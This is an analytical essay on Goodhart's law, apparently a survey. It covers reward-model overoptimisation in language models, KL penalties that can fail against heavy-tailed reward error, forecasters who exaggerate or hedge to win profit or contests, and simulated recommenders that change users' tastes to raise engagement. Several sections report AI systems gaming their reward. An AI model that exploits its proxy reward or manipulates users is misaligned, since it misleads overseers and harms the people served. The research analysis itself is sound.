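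For a goal and an error that are jointly normal, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the average goal value above a high cut-off m is about

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = b = 1 and c = 0 this gives the familiar m/2. If the goal varies more than the error, the fraction is always positive and the goal keeps rising. It can be negative if the error varies more. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of cut-off costs a quarter of a point of the goal. But that proxy was negatively correlated with the goal from the start, which ordinary data would have revealed. In the jointly normal case a good proxy never turns bad.

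Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude more generally that dependence makes no difference to the type of effect when both tails are light. This goes beyond what they prove, and a footnote by Kwa and colleagues gives a counterexample in which stronger selection first raises the average goal value and then lowers it, although both tails are light. The goal is normal with variance 1. The score is exact for items whose goal value lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and items inside that range get a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. Items that score above 1 have an average goal value of 0.74, but those that score above 3 average only 0.34, because most of them are mediocre items with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit under extreme selection as 0. It is actually 1, but either way the goal stops far short of the score.

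For heavy-tailed errors, Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse one constructed example, in which the error tends to be larger when the goal value is smaller. Stricter selection drives the goal value to zero, its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. The example shows that knowing how heavy the tail is isn't enough to predict the effect of stricter selection, because the effect also depends on which items tend to have larger errors. It doesn't show that lighter tails are worse in general.

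### Overoptimisation in reward models

The best-known measurements come from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to track the true goal while a language model optimised a proxy for it. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" judge in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of replies. They then optimised GPT-3 series language models against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

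They measured optimisation pressure by how far the language model had moved from its starting point. The *KL divergence* of a new model P from the original Q is

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

summed over possible outputs x. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and grows as P favours outputs that Q would rarely have written. Choosing the best of n replies has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With d = √KL, the gold scores followed two curves:

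best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the power-law exponent. On the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 replies. Losing all the gains would require choosing from about 200 billion. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same gains and losses, so an equal d does not mean equal optimisation pressure under the two methods.

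The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score and reduced its later decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but it did not overoptimise noticeably more.

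Independent normal noise cannot produce a fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. They warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so the experiments do not capture adversarial effects and the curves may not hold for systems capable of such manipulation. Language models have since become much more capable, which makes it riskier to extrapolate from the 2022 curves. The design also leaves out any difference between the judge's ratings and what people want.

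Recent work supports the general pattern but changes some details. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), performance also degrades at high KL divergence under direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the synthetic design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It finds that performance grows roughly as

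√min(log M, K),

where M is now the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. For small K this is √K, or d, which matches the early rise in the 2022 curves. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation gains nothing without more data, and data helps very slowly. Doubling the ceiling means raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. The formula levels off where the 2022 best-of-n curve turns down. But K is a budget, which an optimiser need not spend in full, so the result is better read as a limit on what optimisation can gain than as evidence that too much of it is harmless.

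### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training to keep the model close to its original behaviour, where the reward model should be more reliable. In the 2022 experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

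Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model writes replies whose error exceeds t with probability t^−2.5. A new model writes a reply with an error above one million once in every 10,000 replies, and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score is higher by more than 100, although almost all of its replies are no better. Its KL divergence is only about 0.0024, roughly one-eightieth of the divergence from choosing the better of two replies. If the original model's probability were e^−t instead, the same change would have a KL divergence of about 100, and any reasonable penalty would rule it out.

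The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with extreme scores. Using their best find in 1% of replies would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. They could search only a tiny part of the possible text, so the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

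They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded goal, relaxing the penalty raises the goal without limit. Under those conditions, the 2022 decline should not have happened. Their preferred explanation is that the errors depended on the goal, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors. A bounded reward would prevent the failure in the theorem, but it would not stop a reward model from systematically scoring bad replies above good ones.

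### What early stopping requires

The alternative is to stop optimising before the goal declines. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They blended each true reward with a second random reward to create proxies that differed from it by varying amounts, then increased the optimisation pressure in steps. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the rewards were random, this figure is not an estimate for any commercial system, but it shows that a decline is neither rare nor inevitable.

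"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" explains this geometrically. Each way of behaving is a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible behaviours fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in that space. Training moves the point in the proxy reward's direction. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, both rise at first. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along the surface, and the true reward may then fall while the proxy keeps rising.

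To apply the stopping rule, the developer needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. A step at angle φ to the proxy may be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true reward, so it could lower the true reward if φ + θ exceeds 90°. The developer therefore stops once the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its greatest possible rate. If θ is 30°, the threshold is half that rate.

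The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If the developer sets θ too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule. The method also needs estimates of how often the system takes each action, which require a lot of computation for a large system.

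A news feed's operator would need to know how far clicks can diverge from accuracy across every post the feed might show, including those not yet written. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but reliable measure, such as expert judgement. An operator who can pay for that could more easily run the stepwise test for extremal effects, fact-checking the feed after each increase in pressure. However, this test detects harm only after it has begun.

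### Heavy-tailed attention is not heavy-tailed error

A few posts usually attract a large share of all views, which makes it tempting to apply the tail theorems directly to media. But those theorems concern the gap between proxy and goal, and views can be heavy-tailed without harming the ranking. Suppose

views = e^(quality + luck),

where quality and luck are independent and normal with variance 1. One post in a thousand then gets at least 79 times as many views as the typical post. Yet ranking by views gives exactly the same order as ranking by quality plus luck, so the most-viewed posts are still the best on average.

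Ranking by predicted click probability can favour falsehoods, such as the report of a stopped vote count, even though a probability can never exceed 1 and so has no heavy tail.

The scale of the measure matters more when developers train a system to maximise average views, because one post with ten million views then counts as much as ten thousand posts with a thousand each. Kwa and colleagues' theorem on KL penalties applies here because it requires only that the reward be heavy-tailed, not that the error be independent. In the example above, a system could in principle gain very high average views from a few hits while typical quality barely changed. Rewarding the logarithm of views would remove this risk without changing how posts rank against each other.

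Capping the reward can backfire in trading, where returns are heavy-tailed. Extreme gains and losses count towards the profit a fund wants. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that recommenders produce heavy-tailed errors by changing their users. In their toy simulation, a user's taste drifts towards whatever the recommender has shown, and the company's test underestimates this drift. Test scores correlated with actual satisfaction at 0.8 across many candidate algorithms, but the algorithm with the best test score achieved a satisfaction of 986 when 56,539 was possible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive rather than compelling, and they acknowledge that their theorems don't apply to deployed recommenders, where the goal and the error are probably dependent.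 Finding out whether a real feed has the dangerous kind of error would require checking the accuracy of posts at every level of the score, including many from the very top.

### A proxy that leaves something out

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth studies a different model, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. The proxy measures only some of the features that matter, and all of the features compete for limited resources. One of Neth's examples can be recast as a newsroom that divides its effort between liveliness x and fact-checking y. The value of its work is x + y, its budget requires 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and clicks depend only on x. A newsroom that maximises clicks reaches x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If it starts at x = y = 3, the value of its work falls from 6 to about 4.25.

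The example is a good reason to doubt the assumption that G and ξ are independent in the model M = G + ξ, though Neth does not discuss that model. In the example, the error ξ is x − (x + y) = −y, so it grows by exactly as much as fact-checking declines. The harm comes from the trade-off and does not require the error to be heavy-tailed.

Neth objects to the condition under which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predict harm. It excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and it guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough. Neth proposes a simpler condition, that at least one omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than they were. The newsroom that starts at x = y = 3 meets this condition. One that starts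 at x = y = 2 does not, and maximising clicks raises the value of its work from 4 to 4.25.

A defender of the noise model can reply that Neth's result assumes someone can keep moving resources from the omitted features to the measured ones until the proxy reaches its maximum. Neth concedes that the result describes only the long run and does not show how soon the harm begins. A feed that ranks finished posts takes no time away from fact-checking, so the noise model is reasonable there, provided it allows the errors in the scores to depend on quality. Neth's model fits better once writers, or a language model in training, can give up accuracy to gain clicks.

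## Why a profitable or popular forecaster need not be accurate

A forecast is easier to check than a news post because the event either happens or doesn't. People who bet on wrong forecasts tend to lose money, but how good a proxy profit is for accuracy depends on how the forecaster sizes the bets and on what other forecasters do.

Suppose a contract pays 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so its price can be read as a probability. A market covers two equally common types of event and prices both at 0.5. The first type happens 60% of the time and the second type 50%. Model A always forecasts 0.5. Model B forecasts 0.9 for the first type and 0.5 for the second. A's expected Brier score is 0.25 and B's is 0.29. Lower scores are better, so B is less accurate.

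Suppose one trader follows each model, trading one contract whenever the forecast differs from the price. The trader using A never trades and earns nothing. The trader using B pays 0.5 for a contract on every event of the first type. These contracts are worth 0.6 on average, so the trader earns an average of 0.1 on each. A company that kept the more profitable model would keep B, and an insurer who later relied on B's forecast of 0.9 would set premiums for a risk 1.5 times the real one.

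### Being on the right side of the price

Write r for the true probability, m for the market price and t for the trader's forecast. The expected profit on one contract is

r − m if t > m, and m − r if t < m.

The forecast determines only which side the trader takes, so forecasts of 0.51, 0.6 and 0.9 all earn the same 0.1. Training a model on this profit therefore neither encourages nor corrects exaggeration.

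Hubáček and Šír (2020) argue in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* that a trader can profit with a less accurate model than the market maker's. A *market maker*, such as a bookmaker, has to post a price for every event. The trader sees that price before deciding whether to bet and on which side, so the trader needs only the direction of the market maker's error, which is easier to estimate than the probability itself. If the true probability, the market maker's estimate and the trader's estimate were three unrelated random numbers, the trader would be on the right side in four of their six possible orders.

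That result is weaker than it looks, because anyone could profit in such a market by selling expensive contracts and buying cheap ones. Contracts priced at 0.9, for example, would pay out only half the time. For a more realistic case, Hubáček and Šír assume that the price is right on average at every level of the true probability. Profit then depends on how the trader's errors relate to the market maker's. If the two always err in opposite directions, the true probability lies between the forecast and the price, so every trade is on the right side and even a perfect forecaster would earn no more at fixed stakes. If the two always err in the same direction and the trader's errors are larger, every trade loses.

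In their simulation of 10,000 rounds of betting, models that picked the winner about 70% of the time had an average profit of 3.1% at equal stakes when the correlation between the model's and the bookmaker's probabilities was 0.85, but lost 5.5% when it was 0.95. More accurate models still earned more. At a correlation of 0.95, a model that was right 73% of the time earned 11.9%.

Hubáček and Šír say the trader can profit with no information advantage, which is true only if the advantage means being more accurate overall. B's forecasts contain information the price lacks, because they separate the first type of event from the second. Anyone who checked B's record would find that events it put at 0.9 happened 60% of the time, and could make B a perfect model by replacing 0.9 with 0.6. If the price already reflected all the information in the forecasts, no betting strategy based on them would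 make money on average. Profit at fixed stakes therefore rewards finding mispriced events but not *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

A forecaster can also lose money while being more accurate than the market. Suppose the market prices eleven events at 0.5. One has a true chance of 0.6, which the model forecasts correctly. The other ten have a true chance of 0.52, and the model puts them at 0.49. A trader who follows the model and trades one share per event gains 0.1 on average on the first event and loses 0.02 on each of the others, for a total expected loss of 0.1. The model's total expected Brier penalty is still 0.005 lower than the market's, because the Brier score squares errors and so gives more weight to the market's large error on the first event than to the model's small errors on the other ten.

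Hubáček and Šír tested their idea on 9,093 basketball games from the American professional league, the NBA. They trained neural networks on player statistics to minimise

(t − y)² − γ(t − m)²,

where y is the result (1 or 0) and γ sets how strongly training rewards disagreement with the bookmaker. Raising γ from 0 to 0.4 lowered the share of winners the model picked from 67.6% to 67.2%. The bookmakers picked about 69%. Profit rose from 0.38% to 1.74% when the stakes were chosen to maximise the expected *Sharpe ratio*, the average return divided by its variability. With equal stakes, the case the theory covers, the models lost money at every setting. The theory leaves out the bookmaker's margin, which was about 2.5% to 4.5% in these data. The experiment is decent evidence that profit can rise while accuracy falls, but weaker evidence that a bad model can beat a real market.

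A margin restores some of the penalty for exaggeration. If a contract costs 0.53 and the event has a 52% chance, a trader who believes 0.9 buys it and loses on average, while a well-calibrated trader stays out. A market maker who notices that most orders are to buy can also raise the price, which reduces B's profit.

### When the forecast sets the size of the bet

Many traders bet more when they are more confident. The *Kelly rule* makes this precise by choosing the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which gives the fastest long-run growth if the forecast is right. For a contract at price m and a forecast t above it, the rule stakes the fraction

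f = (t − m)/(1 − m)

of the trader's wealth. With B's forecast of 0.9 and a price of 0.5, this is 80%. The true chance of 0.6 justifies only 20%. At even odds, a win multiplies the trader's wealth by 1.8 and a loss multiplies it by 0.2, so the expected change in log wealth per bet is

0.6 × log 1.8 + 0.4 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.29.

The most likely result of ten bets is six wins and four losses, which would leave the trader with about 5% of the original money. With the same results, a trader who staked 20% of their money on each bet would have gained 0.02 in log wealth per bet on average.

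The general formula uses the KL divergence, which measured earlier how far a language model had moved from its starting point. Here it measures how far a probability is from the truth:

expected log growth = KL(truth, price) − KL(truth, forecast).

A Kelly trader's wealth therefore grows only if the forecast is closer to the truth than the price is. In the eleven-event example, Kelly stakes would make money even though fixed stakes lost it.

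Traders often stake half of what the Kelly rule recommends to protect against errors in their forecasts, which also protects a bad forecaster. With half stakes, B's expected log growth is about −0.002 per bet, which is almost break-even. Hubáček and Šír give a case in which the true chance is 0.5, the price 0.3 and the forecast 0.7. The price and the forecast are both off by 0.2, so full Kelly stakes neither grow nor shrink the trader's wealth in the long run. Half stakes make it grow by about 9% per bet.

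Log wealth describes a typical account, but a company may look at total profit instead. At full Kelly stakes, B's *average* wealth grows by 16% per bet because a few lucky accounts win very large amounts. If the company ran B on a thousand separate accounts for ten bets each, their combined money would be expected to grow more than fourfold, although only about one account in six would end ahead. Optimising for profit penalises miscalibration only when the stakes depend on the forecast and the company cares about long-run growth.

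### Contests for the top score

A forecaster who is paid according to a proper scoring rule can expect to earn the most by reporting their true beliefs. But reputations, prizes and jobs usually go to whoever ranks highest. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) mentions the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical tournament that named its top 2% "superforecasters", and the million-dollar prize Netflix offered for the algorithm that best predicted film ratings.

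Suppose ten forecasters all know that an event has a 60% chance, and the lowest Brier score wins the only prize. If all ten report 0.6, they tie and each wins a tenth of the time. If one reports 1 instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. The exaggeration worsens the forecaster's expected score from 0.24 to 0.40 but multiplies the chance of winning by six.

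A forecaster who cares mainly about accuracy may still exaggerate a little. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) model forecasters who value both a good score and beating a rival, and find that such forecasters should typically shift their reports towards 0 or 1. In the ten-forecaster example, reporting 0.61 wins just as often as reporting 1 and adds only 0.0001 to the expected penalty.

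Exaggeration stops being an advantage once everyone does it. If the nine rivals all report 1, a tenth forecaster who also reports 1 ties with them and wins 10% of the time, but one who reports 0.6 wins alone the 40% of the time that the event doesn't happen. The contest rewards forecasts that differ from the crowd's in a direction that is likely to prove right, and exaggeration is the way to do that when the others are honest.

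Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, to predict college basketball results. According to Witkowski and colleagues, he told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. His account shows that a contestant can optimise directly for rank, though not how common this is.

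A company can end up picking an AI model that makes extreme forecasts even if no forecaster exaggerates on purpose. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, nine models forecast 0.6 and one forecasts 1, a company that keeps the top scorer after that single event will keep the extreme model 60% of the time. After ten independent events with the same chance, the extreme model comes top only about 6% of the time. But if one factor decides all ten events, such as a national swing that decides ten local elections, they count as a single event and the figure goes back to 60%.

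Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, prove that honesty is not always the best strategy for forecasters who can choose what to report, even in a contest with many events, contrary to a common belief. In their counterexample, one forecaster knows the true chances and the others know nothing, and the well-informed forecaster gains by reporting probabilities less extreme than the true ones.

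Suppose a forecaster competes against one rival on ten independent events, each with a 90% chance of happening, and the rival reports 0.5 for all of them. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.9 each time, they win if more than seven events happen and tie if exactly seven do. If they report 0.7 instead, they win if more than six happen and tie if exactly six do. Reporting 0.7 raises their chance of winning from about 96% to 99%, but it also raises their expected Brier penalty by 0.04 per event.

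The incentive to hedge persists in long contests, but it may matter little in practice, because with 32 such events the honest leader already wins about 99.9% of the time. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will be roughly truthful if each is uncertain enough about the other's quality and about the outcomes. The problem they identify is therefore most serious in contests with a clear favourite.

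Distorted reports can even improve a group's forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and two co-authors in which a simple average is more accurate when forecasters report strategically than when they report honestly. An average of honest forecasts tends to give too much weight to shared information and too little to private information. Competing forecasters move away from the shared view, which helps correct this. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts usually beat simple averages and can use honest reports.

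Competition by itself does not have to distort. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, pay each forecaster the difference between their own score and the others' average. A forecaster cannot change the others' scores, so the best report is still the honest one. Witkowski and colleagues turn this into a lottery for a single prize. With n forecasters and scores R between 0 and 1, where higher is better, forecaster i wins with probability

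1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average R of the others).

In the ten-forecaster example, reporting 1 instead of 0.6 now lowers the chance of winning from 10% to 8.4%. The contest needs some randomness because, as Witkowski and colleagues prove, no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly best. Luck therefore plays a large part. On a single event, even a perfect forecaster among ten can win at most 20% of the time. Running a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries picks out the best forecaster in the long run, provided the events are independent.

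### Forecasting what other traders will think

Many traders sell long before anyone learns what an asset is really worth, so their profit depends on the selling price, and therefore on what other traders believe by then. Keynes, in *The general theory of employment, interest and money*, compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize went to the reader whose choice came closest to the average preference of all the competitors. Competitors therefore had to guess "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", rather than pick the faces that they, or even most people, found prettiest. Keynes believed that some people went further, trying to anticipate those guesses too.

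Each further level of predicting other traders' predictions can move the price further from the truth. Suppose a share is worth 120, but a public report values it at 100. Every trader has also done private research, which is right on average and as reliable as the report. A sensible trader averages the two sources, so the average estimate is 110. To predict this average estimate, each trader takes their own estimate as the best guess of the share's value and averages it with the report's 100. These predictions average 105. When traders predict that average in turn, their predictions average 102.5. The public report gains weight at every step because everyone knows that everyone else has read it.

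A trading program rewarded for one-week profits in this market would learn to predict 102.5. That forecast would match next week's price but fall 17.5 short of the share's value. A trader who correctly values the share at 120 but has to sell in a week also gets only 102.5. One who can hold the share until its value becomes public gets the full 120, so a longer horizon ties profit more closely to accuracy about value. Keynes accepted that some investors buy for long-term value and wrote that it makes "a vast difference" whether they outweigh the game-players.

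Concern for reputation can discourage honest forecasts. The National's *Keynes was right about markets* quotes Keynes's remark that it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". A fund manager who expects a crash but would lose the job for being wrong alone has a reason to invest like everyone else, which pulls forecasts towards the consensus. A single prize for the top score pushes forecasts away from the consensus, but it does not reward honesty either.

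### A market that pays for accuracy

The economist Robin Hanson designed a market in which profit is the improvement in a proper score. A *market scoring rule* starts with a published probability, which anyone may change. Each trader receives the score of the new probability and pays the score of the one it replaced. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, explains that the rule acts as an automatic market maker when there are many traders and as an ordinary scoring rule when there are few. In the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the price from p₀ to p₁ receives

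b · log(p₁/p₀) if the event happens, and b · log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it does not.

The sponsor sets the size of the payments by choosing the subsidy parameter b. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* interprets b as how much the sponsor values information on the question, because a larger b pays for more research.

With b = 100, a trader who moves the price from 0.5 to the true probability of 0.6 buys about 40 contracts for 22.3. The trader gains 18.2 if the event happens and loses 22.3 if it doesn't, an expected profit of about 2.0. A trader who believed B would buy about 220 contracts, pushing the price to 0.9. The last of these contracts cost nearly 0.9 each but are worth 0.6, and the trader's expected loss is 29.

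That loss is 100 times the Kelly trader's loss in log wealth. The two calculations match because both depend on how much closer the new probability is to the truth than the old one was. The table compares what different reports earn on an event with a true chance of 0.6 and a price of 0.5. The contest column assumes nine rivals who report 0.6.

| Report | Expected Brier penalty | Profit on one contract | Log growth with Kelly stakes | Chance of winning the contest | Profit under Hanson's rule (b = 100) |
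|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.1 | −0.002 | 60% | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.1 | −0.29 | 60% | −29 |

Sponsors still have to decide which kind of accuracy they want. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which an event has a true chance of 0.7 and two forecasters report 0.9 and 0.51. The Brier score favours 0.51, while the spherical score, another proper rule, favours 0.9. Under both rules, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe, but the rules rank mistaken forecasters differently.

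Hanson's rule stops rewarding accuracy when a trader has something to gain outside the market. Suppose a political campaign wants newspapers to report that its candidate has an 80% chance of winning, when the price and the true chance are both 0.6. Moving the price to 0.8 costs the campaign about 10.5 in expectation, and the publicity may be worth that much to it. Anyone who knows the true chance can expect to earn the same 10.5 by moving the price back, so the false price lasts only if other traders lack the money, attention or confidence to correct it. A different problem arises when a trader can influence the event. An employee who bets that a project will be late can delay it, which harms the company even though the forecast turns out to be accurate.

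Traders who can trade again later can also profit by misleading others. Suppose a trader knows the true probability is 0.6 while the price is 0.5. The trader first pushes the price down to 0.4, at an expected loss of 6.1. If others take this as news and push the price to 0.3, the trader then raises it to 0.6 for an expected gain of 19.2. The trader makes about 13 in total, compared with 2.0 from trading honestly. If nobody reacts, the trader moves the price from 0.4 to 0.6 and still makes 2.0 overall. Bluffing does worse than trading honestly only if somebody else corrects the price before the trader does.

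If a trader plans to sell before the event is decided, their profit depends on what other traders will pay, as in Keynes's competition. In play-money markets that rank traders by their balance, as in other winner-take-all contests, a risky bet may offer the best chance of finishing first. Witkowski and colleagues note that a simple remedy is to award the prize by lottery, with each trader's chance of winning proportional to their balance. As long as no play money leaves the market, the best strategy is then to maximise the expected balance.

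## Simulations of recommenders and trading agents

A recommender can influence what it predicts, because what it shows people today affects what they click on tomorrow. Recorded clicks are a poor way to study this, since they contain only people's reactions to what the old system showed them. Researchers therefore simulate the users or the market. They set what a simulated user really likes or what a share is really worth, so they can compare these values directly with the clicks or the profit.

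### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Write θ for a model's parameters, ℓ for its loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) and D(θ) for the data that people generate once the model is in use. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

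PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Companies usually cope with changing data by retraining, which finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced. If retraining returns the same model, that model is *performatively stable*. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. The two generally differ because retraining doesn't account for how a new model would change the data.

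Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example can be recast as a news app. Without the app's influence, half of its readers would open a political story 70% of the time, because they follow politics, and the other half would open it 30% of the time. The app displays the story more prominently to readers with a higher forecast chance of opening it. Each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% therefore adds a fifth of a point to the true chance, and each point below 50% subtracts a fifth of a point.

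The first model forecasts that the political readers will open the story 70% of the time. Once it is in use, they open it 74% of the time. The company retrains the model to forecast 74%, and the true figure becomes 74.8%. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 75%, where it matches the readers' behaviour and the expected Brier penalty is 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% would have a lower expected penalty, about 0.183, even though only 76.7% of these readers would then open the story.

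The app's expected Brier penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is its forecast and q is the actual probability of a click. The app can lower the second term by making its readers more predictable, and this reduction outweighs the penalty for a forecast that is nearly seven points too high. A proper scoring rule therefore stops rewarding honest forecasts once the forecaster can influence the event. The stable model's forecasts are honest, but the model has also raised its readers' click probability from 70% to 75%. A company that checked the forecasts against new clicks would find perfect calibration and no sign of this change.

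Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss has a sufficiently well-defined minimum and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. Otherwise, retraining may never converge. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. Later work extended the convergence results, and the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) covers cases with several competing predictors and with generative models that learn from their own output. Retraining these generative models converges if the generated share of the training data is small enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) links its results on retraining language models to the same theory. All these results concern whether retraining converges and how well the final model predicts, not whether readers are better informed.

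### Recommenders that gain by changing their users

A system rated on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when an algorithm learns to do the second. They call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the algorithm would not learn to act on it. A *myopic* algorithm, which is rewarded only for the current step, should never give up accuracy now to make users easier to predict later.

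Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs 0.5 immediately and earns 1 on the next step. A myopic agent should defect every time, and with ordinary training it did. They then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each copy was still trained to maximise only its immediate reward. Copies that happened to cooperate collected more reward over time, so they survived.

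A company's live test can select in a similar way if each group of users keeps the same version of a feed for months, because a version that changes its users in profitable ways can then get the best results.

In a second simulation, a recommender chose the top news article for a series of users. Showing a user an article increased interest in its topic among users of the same type, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training selected for accuracy in predicting clicks. Accuracy improved faster than with ordinary training, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left.

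Krueger and colleagues compared systems at equal accuracy, because a better predictor might change its users more for that reason alone. Below 60% accuracy, population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did, and above 60% it changed them more. They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that it cannot benefit from its own earlier actions. This almost eliminated the problem in the small game but did not work well in the recommender.

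Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how much worse off users were, judged by their earlier tastes, when a recommender changed their tastes. In their simulation, a user's taste is a vector u, each item is a vector x, and the item's value to the user is the dot product x·u. For vectors of length 1, this is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Users gradually shift towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also choose less randomly, so a recommender that moves users towards those tastes can reliably get more engagement.

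If a feed turns a user's taste by 90° and then serves the new taste perfectly, each item is worth 1 by the new taste and 0 by the old one. Ordinary engagement figures count only the 1. Carroll and colleagues also valued the chosen items by the user's initial taste and by the taste the user would have developed with a random feed, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender. They trained a myopic recommender and a long-horizon one, then trained each again with these two valuations added to its reward at equal weight, which in effect penalises moving users away from either taste. The table gives total values, averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

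| Recommender | By current taste (engagement) | By initial taste | By taste after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender earned 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but the items its users chose had no value when judged by their original tastes. The myopic recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less. In the terms used earlier, this is a causal Goodhart effect, because the recommender raised measured engagement by changing the people whose clicks it counts.

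With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both reference tastes. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by 30%, to below that of the plain myopic system, which would matter to a company that sells attention. They also judge the recommenders by the sum of the three valuations, on which the penalised long-horizon system scores 16.05 and the unpenalised one 6.33. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because the penalised system was trained to maximise this sum, so the individual valuations are more informative.

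None of the columns measures truth. The penalty would also discourage a feed that led a reader from rumours to reliable reporting, because the reader would move away from their initial taste. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will flag some harmless changes. The simulation is only indirectly relevant to accuracy. If people who like rumours click more predictably, a long-horizon recommender can earn more reward by giving more users a taste for rumours.

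### Traders that learn to hide what they know

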